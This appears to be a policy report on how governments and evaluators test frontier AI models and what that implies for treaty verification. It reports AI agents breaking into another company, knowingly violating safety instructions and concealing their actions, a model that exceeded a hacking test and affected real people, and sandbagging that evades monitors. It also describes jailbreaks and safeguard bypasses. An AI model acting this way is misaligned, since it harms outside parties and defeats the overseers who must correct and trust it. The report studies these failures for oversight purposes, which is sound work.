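When it presented the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons. The immediate one was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it warned that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. It also warned that no single company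 or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but made no recommendations.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition is broader than the one in the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. Agents that spent days breaking into another company before their developer noticed come close to meeting the panel's definition but fall well short of the report's. Governments that read both documents could easily mistake this difference in definition for a change in the evidence.

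Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the panel had misread the case. In their view, the system did what its makers had set it up to do. OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also objected to passages that treat the agents' written reasoning as a record of motives, such as one saying that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the group's benefit. They consider corporate liability already sufficient grounds for action, without needing a contested theory of catastrophic risk.

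The two readings are largely compatible, because training helps explain why the agents tried and poor security helps explain why they succeeded. The panel acknowledged the security failures and discussed civil liability and the difficulty of proving causation and defining reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues are more persuasive about the brief's balance. They found that it concentrated on alignment and technical controls and covered the company's choices much less.

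### Investigating or interpreting

The panel's sources probably explain some of that imbalance. It relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI published its internal findings on 26 August, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed some matters. The panel had no way to obtain that information.

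METR had more access, but on OpenAI's terms. The opening of its report, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, one week of an episode that began in May. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators' task was to understand how the agents had behaved. Finding out which manager had approved the network restrictions, or whether an engineer had warned that they were too weak, would have required emails, meeting notes and interviews under oath.

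Several American authorities may be able to get such material. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general. Alabama, California, Florida and Montana have each opened their own, and California's attorney general has served an investigative subpoena. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even these inquiries could help the company defend itself if they focus on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions.

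So the panel could interpret the incident but not investigate it. Its interpretation was still useful, because the brief came out 26 days after OpenAI's findings and placed one company's failure beside other research in a form that any government could read. The IPCC cannot compel evidence either, but it has less need to, because much of its data comes from satellites, weather stations and universities, and thousands of scientists can check the data. The AI panel had to rely on the company whose conduct was in question for much of what it knew.

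That dependence would make treaty verification unworkable. The incident came to light because its victim, Hugging Face, went to the authorities. OpenAI then published an account and let outsiders in for six days. A state that secretly broke an agreement on AI development would have good reason to do neither, and an undeclared training run might not harm anyone who could report it.

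## The UK AI Security Institute and testing by agreement

The UN panel could review only what companies and researchers had disclosed. The UK AI Security Institute can produce its own evidence because developers give it access to their models, often before release, and its staff test what the models can do. No law requires developers to take part. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute's history shows what a skilled public body can learn when developers cooperate, and that their cooperation can lapse suddenly.

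### From taskforce to institute

Araujo and colleagues trace the institute to a Foundation Model Taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the Bletchley summit. The United States and Japan soon followed with similar non-regulatory bodies. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, both evaluates general-purpose models and regulates the AI market. By 2024, some analysts were warning that the first institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

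In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflects a focus on serious AI risks with security implications.

The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has grown quickly. Its *Fourth progress report*, from spring 2024, reported a technical team of more than 30 researchers. By June 2026 the institute listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

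The institute's legal powers have not grown along with it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation would change this. The institute does not present itself as a regulator either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help developers agree on standards and says it does not want to mandate requirements.

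### How the institute tests a model

To begin a test, the developer lets the institute's staff send requests to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the checkpoint sometimes predates the public release or has different safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a 2026 test of hacking ability in which Claude Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Testers need this kind of access because they cannot tell whether a model is able to attack a computer if it refuses to try. They often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), so they may miss abilities that fine-tuning would bring out.

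Staff then choose which risks to examine. The institute's main areas are hacking, chemistry and biology, a model's ability to work without supervision and to evade human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. No tester has time to test everything. France's national institute, whose advice appears in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), recommends starting from the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change it. Tests that need few resources come first, to find out whether a more demanding one is worth running.

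The institute then builds tasks. To test scientific knowledge, it wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and as many in chemistry. In longer tasks, the model must write a complete laboratory protocol, which graders score out of ten. A score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Staff had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory to validate the scores. In cybersecurity, many tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden text. In the hardest ones, it must carry out several such break-ins in sequence across a network of computers.

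A model that only writes text cannot break into a computer system, so staff at the AI Security Institute connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. They usually run each task ten times and average the results. The score depends heavily on the scaffold. In one experiment, two weeks of improvements to the scaffold raised a model's success rate on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing that an unimproved one needed. A test result is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of the model's abilities, and the Institute acknowledges that it may be underestimating the most that models can do.

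Raw scores are hard to interpret without a human comparison. People with doctorates or equivalent experience answered the same science questions and scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The comparison is weaker for hacking and software tasks because it relies on experts' estimates of how long a person would need. If those estimates are twice the true times, a model reported to complete hour-long tasks is completing half-hour ones.

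To test safeguards, the institute's staff pose as malicious users and search for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model answer a wide range of requests that its developer trained it to refuse. They have found one in every system they have tested, so a pass-or-fail result would no longer distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. The institute instead measures how much expert time an attack takes.

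The AI Security Institute gives its results to the developer, which can repair the flaws, and to government. The public has received much less. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. The full report does not name the models or companies behind its scores, and it omits details of high-risk tasks. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for dangerous material such as jailbreak methods and weapons-related data. By that standard, the British report is too secretive. Naming the weakest system might help attackers choose a target, but withholding every name also spares developers embarrassment.

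### What the tests have found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models over two years. Its best evidence of progress in safety comes from two systems that companies released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours and a new method. Biological misuse was among the risks that developers guarded against most heavily, and other safeguards remained much weaker. A model's capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The AI Security Institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

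The biology results are more worrying. The institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus, one of the steps in making it in a laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with a model would have, with a range of 41% to 66% across the interval. A feasible protocol still falls short of a working virus. But a government body ran this study, whereas the International AI Safety Report had to rely on a developer's study of its own models for much of its evidence on this question.

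In cybersecurity, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025, and the length of the tasks they could complete doubled roughly every eight months. Those levels are now out of date. In a later comparison, which the AI Security Institute summarised in 2026, two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A hacking ability that a Western developer puts behind strong safeguards may therefore be available without them about half a year later.

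In a capture-the-flag exercise meant to measure Claude Mythos 5's skill, the institute deliberately gave the model internet access, as a real attacker would have. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations who had never agreed to take part. The test therefore also taught staff something about the model's conduct. The institute published an account in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design, and could resume most of its work.

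In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the institute's pre-deployment tests show frontier models becoming harder to oversee.

### Who can withhold a model

Developers can decline to submit a model, and they decide when to hand it over. Anthropic declined for the first time with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences that it launched on 1 September 2026. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company made the model available only to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. In the same week, the institute tested Astra, a model from OpenAI, which is also an American company, and OpenAI released it. This schedule suggests that a developer might have little time to act on a bad result,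 unless testing had begun earlier.

Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI followed on 22 September, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This policy is hard to reconcile with the Astra test, unless American agencies had finished testing Astra first.

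The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had held back since the start of September, the delay was probably closer to six weeks. Even 17 days is a long time when a company can launch two important models three weeks apart, as Anthropic did that month.

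The developer's consent is therefore not enough, because its home government can also object. In June, the US government had already imposed temporary export restrictions that kept foreign users from Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). In July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would only partly solve the problem, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there.

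It is harder to establish whether a test has ever changed a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of the institute's parent department, credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before deployment. The institute says it works with developers to fix the flaws it finds, and these repairs are the clearest effect of its tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists no release that a developer delayed or cancelled because of a result. It also omits the models' names, so outsiders cannot match a flaw to a product. A developer may have postponed a launch privately, but public evidence supports only the conclusion that the institute helps companies release safer versions of models they already intend to release.

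Testing just before release may also come too late. The AI Security Institute wrote in October that risks now emerge while developers are still building their systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and evaluation, so a test of the finished product could not have prevented the break-in.

If American developers stopped cooperating altogether, the institute could still test open-weight models, which requires nobody's permission. The figures above suggest these models lag the best closed ones by four to seven months, or between a half and seven-eighths of an eight-month doubling period. They would therefore complete hacking tasks roughly 55% to 70% as long as the best closed models could. If progress has sped up since 2025, the gap would be wider. Such a gap would be tolerable for following a trend, but tests of open-weight models would not show whether a particular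 new closed model is safe to release.

### What consent shows about concealment

The institute's record is strong evidence that a government can learn to test AI systems well. In three years Britain recruited more than 100 technical staff, despite paying less than private companies, and they broke the safeguards of every system they tested. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. Countries without Britain's money or supply of researchers might find this hard to repeat.

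The institute did not have to detect hidden models for any of this work. Developers chose what to submit, and they had good reason to want the flaws found, because a jailbreak that criminals discovered after release would do them more harm. A government concealing a military system wants to keep it from being examined. It could submit a genuine, harmless model and keep the dangerous one in another building, and the institute's report would then be accurate about the model it tested but would not cover the dangerous one.

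A state could also hide the abilities of the model it did submit. Some models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. The AI Security Institute tried to detect this with monitors that examined a model's answers and written reasoning, and with a probe that searched its internal activity for signs of deception. The probe worked well on small models, but both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a complicated task. Detection was also harder when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to underperform. A dishonest state could use the same training, and an inspector with only an ordinary remote connection could not use the probe.

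The institute has also looked for sandbagging in its ordinary work, using an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose. If the transcripts were independent, a common statistical rule of thumb would put the true rate below about 3 ÷ 2,700, or 0.11%, with 95% confidence. Transcripts from the same model are not fully independent, so the real upper limit is higher. The limit also covers only sandbagging that the monitor could recognise, in models that developers had willingly lent. The search does not show how often the monitor would miss sandbagging by a model that a hostile government had prepared to evade it.

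Getting other governments to accept the findings would also be harder. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the models tested or publish the high-risk tasks, so a foreign government has to trust the institute. That may be enough for an ally but not for a state accused of breaking a treaty.

September's refusals are probably more informative about treaty verification than the years of consent before them. The United States asked companies to withhold models from one of its closest allies, citing its own security, and that concern would apply far more strongly to Chinese inspectors. However, the request was about who tested first, and the administration dropped it within weeks, so it should not lower the prospects for treaty verification too far. A treaty would also give the United States the right to inspect a rival in return, which Britain could not offer, and a government might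 accept a risk in exchange for that right that it would not accept as a favour.

Those who want Britain to work on verification can reasonably reply that inspectors will need people with these skills. Inspection teams must recognise doctored results, interpret a data centre's records, and see a company's secrets without leaking them. The institute already handles unreleased models and keeps dangerous test material private. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff its most critical asset and suggest that it help develop a research agenda in a field such as AI verification with ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. The institute says its interim director in mid-2026 had previously been chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

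The reply is right about skill, but a working inspection also requires the state to give inspectors real access. Suppose the chance of real access is 20%. Raising the chance that the inspectors are competent from 60% to 90% would then raise the chance of a working inspection from 12% to 18%. These figures are invented, but in general better staff, though well worth having, cannot raise the chance of a working inspection above the chance of real access.

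Cavanaugh and Camilleri also argue, less convincingly, that the institute could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. A director from GCHQ may reassure Washington about secrecy but is likely to alarm Beijing. China would also have reason to doubt the independence of an institute whose access to American models can depend on a White House decision. Any government asked to lend it a powerful model could point to the August incident, in which the institute's own controls failed to keep Mythos 5 away from real people.

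## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and testing backed by state power

The British institute can test a new American model only if the developer agrees and the White House does not object. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot require developers to take part either, but it belongs to a government that can keep their products off the market. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2026 the department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

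### From safety institute to standards center

The center began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2024 the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. President Trump took office two months later, and the institute did not take part in the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In May 2025 officials were preparing to rename it, and an early draft of the press release described largely the same responsibilities, including international work, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

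The final name, which commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June, left out "safety". FedScoop judged that the main role was largely unchanged, since the center would still evaluate AI systems' capabilities and vulnerabilities. NIST (2025) described the center as industry's primary contact in government for testing. The purposes behind the testing changed more. Lutnick said of AI, "we're not going to regulate it", and according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the center's tasks included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and securing American dominance of international AI standards.

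In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, to reflect new goals that include innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), reports that a September executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". By November the center was signing its work as CAISSI. Under that name it sought comments on a draft guide to uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), which the old safety institute could also have published.

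This is fairly good evidence that technical work can outlast a change of government, but the new government also set the work's purpose. The old institute and its British counterpart had published a pre-release test of an American model. The model assessments that NIST lists since the change are of Chinese systems, with American models as the comparison. An international body would find it harder to survive this way, because a new purpose that pleased one member government might lead another to leave.

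### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains how the center compares models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had published the model's weights, so the center's staff could run it on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. They tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

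To combine the results, the center borrowed a method from educational testing, in which the models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The center uses a computer to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time. The center concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well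 as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with systems only two months old. The center and DeepSeek disagree about which tests to count, but apparently not about individual scores, since the center reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the center's nine benchmarks and trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three. The center built two of those three itself. Outsiders cannot freely rerun PortBench, the center's private software test, or the abstract-reasoning test, whose questions only a few third parties may have seen.

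It is probably too harsh to say that the American government found a large gap by writing tests on which American models do well. The center committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and keeping questions secret ensures that no model has trained on them. Easy tests also hide differences. Scores of 96% and 90% look close, but the better model fails less than half as often. Still, the eight-month figure depends on giving the five fields equal weight, and the gap in mathematics alone is much smaller.

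Later Chinese models came closer to American ones. The center found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier at hacking (NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). It was harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models had been, but NIST (2026) warned that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

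In July the center and the British institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model earns some credit for triggering a flaw and more as it progresses toward arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leaders, though it finished the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the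 models' abilities rather than the products criminals would find.

That finding was soon outdated as a guide to Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and on 17 September the center called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

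### Would the tested side believe the result?

A company has good reason to doubt a test by a rival state, particularly when the tester is also charged with promoting that state's industry. Publishing the weights largely solves this problem because others can repeat the test, as Japan's AI Safety Institute did with GLM-5.3. The institute's experience also shows why repetition is necessary. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below its predecessor. On 32 of the 41 tasks, the model had never submitted anything for grading. After staff changed three settings in the software that connected the model to its tools, the average rose to 8.34, and GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks.

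Z.ai's own figure was about 8.70, and the American center's was about 9.8. The center counted the best of three attempts at each task while the Japanese testers made only one, which probably explains much of the difference. The rival's estimate was higher than the developer's, and a third country's result was close to both. This agreement is better evidence of the center's competence than any statement of its independence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI also puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

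Relying on the first Japanese result would have been a serious error under a treaty. If the treaty had banned models that score above, say, five points, an inspector who stopped after one attempt would have cleared a model that breaks the limit. The institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks it.

### What published weights leave out

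Once the weights were public, testers did not need anyone's consent to run these tests. But the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, and they could run only a few tests because of how the company hosted the model. If Moonshot had never published the weights, it could have prevented the institutes from testing the model at all.

Even unrestricted testing reveals only what is in the published file. Suppose China had agreed to limit the computing power its companies could use to train any one model. To estimate how much DeepSeek V4 Pro used, a tester would need to know how many parameters it has and how much data it was trained on. The weights show the number of parameters, but the tester would have to rely on DeepSeek for the amount of data. The tester also cannot tell whether DeepSeek or the Chinese army has a stronger unreleased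 model, or whether another company is now training a model that exceeds the limit.

The developer chooses what outsiders see, as with the models that companies lend to the British institute. The center's tests therefore help American officials estimate the minimum that Chinese developers can do, but they are very weak evidence about whether China would keep an agreement that limits what its developers build.

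### How a voluntary test acquired force

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models. It provided for government access up to 30 days before release and ruled out a licensing requirement (Lawfare, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the outcome a licensing system in practice.

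In mid-July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The White House was already reviewing a similar plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose three authors include NIST's former chief AI adviser and the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, compares industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It also notes that companies were still granting access to their models at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

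The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. Under it, the government invites companies to have their models tested for hacking ability before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In early November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what result would count as a failure or what would happen after one.

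On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the administration then created a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out, and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. On 3 December the White House set a timetable for the Accord, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

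In June, testing came closest to being a condition of release. The order still called it voluntary, but any developer deciding whether to cooperate now knew that the government, though not the center itself, could take a finished product off the market in a day. That power comes from export law, which lets the Commerce Department restrict a technology without testing it first, and from the leading developers being American companies with American staff and data centers. The government is also a large customer, and the center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to evaluate AI at the purchasing stage.

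This is useful evidence about one requirement of treaty verification. A state that signs an agreement must be able to make its own companies admit inspectors, and the United States can evidently make a leading developer comply quickly. But that power does not extend abroad, so it gave the United States no means of delaying GLM-5.3. Nor does it make the United States more willing to open an American data centre to Chinese officials. If anything, a government that treats a model as a controlled export is likely to see a foreign inspector as a potential source of leaks.

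### The view from the Netherlands

Allies learned in June that they had no say in the US export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs and climate, told parliament on 31 August that the United States had not warned the Dutch government about it. When members asked about Dutch and European users who lost access to Anthropic's models, Aerdts replied that all users had lost it. Europe had no alternative at the level of Fable and Mythos.

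Aerdts was less worried about the damage because the restrictions had ended, other good models were available, and a ban on any single model would have little effect, at least for now. Open models were also approaching the best closed ones, partly because much of a system's ability comes from the software around the model. The government still wanted more European capacity and access agreements with its partners. It declined to discuss publicly how it would prepare for another cut-off.

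These answers make it less likely that foreign governments would accept American testing as a service to everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations paper predicted that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to treat an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Neither source suggests that the American tests are inaccurate. The Dutch concern is that a country that relies on Washington for models would also rely on it to assess them, and could lose the models and the assessments at the same time.

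### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. One reason for this arrangement is that testing the finished model could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Another, which the evaluation organisation Apollo Research gives in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every agent its staff use.

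*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that evaluators begin by examining how a company monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. GovAI wants the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising an alarm.

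AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, sets out the conditions under which they would consider embedded evaluation credible. It calls for evaluators that the companies do not own and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Each company would host several evaluating organisations, which would be free to publish, protected from retaliation, and given the same access as senior staff who do the same work. A company could remove material only temporarily, and only to protect critical interests such as security, intellectual property and privacy. Some signatories work for organisations that have since begun working inside the companies, so they had a stake in good terms, but they are also best placed to know what a bad contract would prevent evaluators from doing.

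The companies' arrangements meet these conditions unevenly. Anthropic (2026) described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI (2026) described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access equal to senior staff's | Employee-like access for six people from METR | Access within an agreed scope |
| Several organisations | METR; other evaluators get less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
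| Limited redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September. The criticism seems fair, because an evaluator with an agreed scope can examine a problem that OpenAI already recognises, but the problems at Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI had not realised were responsible. Anthropic's arrangement has the opposite weakness, because it depends so heavily on six people from one organisation.

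Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses the remaining difficulty of making sure that an evaluator's access produces useful results. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's logs contain ten records of an agent evading its controls, and an evaluator reads a random 5% of all records. The chance of finding at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the company chooses which 5% the evaluator reads, it can reduce that chance to zero. For access to provide evidence, the evaluator needs control over the sample and some way to check that the logs are complete.

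Apollo Research offers a partial answer in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A developer would make specific safety claims, and evaluators would try to verify or falsify them. "We monitor our agents" is hard to disprove, but an evaluator could disprove "our monitors covered every agent run in October" by finding one unmonitored run from that month.

### Is a resident evaluator like a treaty inspector?

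Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station in large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, since a bank cannot write its examiners' terms or ask them to leave. But it correctly identifies what is new, which is that evaluators work inside the company and test its specific claims against its own records. This is close to how an inspector checks a state's declaration, and much closer than an outside tester sending questions to a finished model.

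Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into four claims. The resemblance is strongest for two of them, that a declared model was developed as described and that it has the required properties. Resident evaluators could find out which records a data centre keeps, how long it takes to trace a training run, and how much a company can redact before a report becomes useless. Inspectors would need to know all of this, and almost nobody outside the companies knows it now. If the arrangements last a year and the evaluators publish damaging findings without losing their places, that would be good evidence that close inspection of a cooperative developer can work.

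The other two claims concern hidden data centres and undeclared work in known ones. An evaluator with wide access might come across undeclared work but could not search for hidden data centres, because Anthropic can only give permission to examine Anthropic. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work under agreements between states and can seek access beyond the sites a state has declared. The hosts' motives also differ. Anthropic and OpenAI invited people they respect, at a time when both companies wanted to show that they were careful, and the evaluators report to the public and the companies. A treaty inspector might come from a rival country and report to its government.

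Changing one of these conditions in a trial would be more informative than running a second year under the present ones. For example, an American company could admit evaluators chosen by a foreign government, or a Chinese developer could admit METR. The September request that kept new models from Britain suggests that even the first option would need White House approval.

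## Joint model tests by the international network of institutes

Government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union have tested models together since 2024, which makes their network the closest thing yet to an intergovernmental testing body. They have worked mostly on open-weight models, so they seldom needed a developer's permission. The network's results are therefore most useful for the narrower question of whether laboratories in different countries get the same score on the same test.

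### Members and mandate

The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations. The network is not based on a treaty and cannot make a developer hand over a model.

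In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American center hosted that meeting, and NIST said two months later that the center would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. But the United States, which helped lead the first joint testing exercise and contributed analysis to the second, does not appear among the participants in the third.

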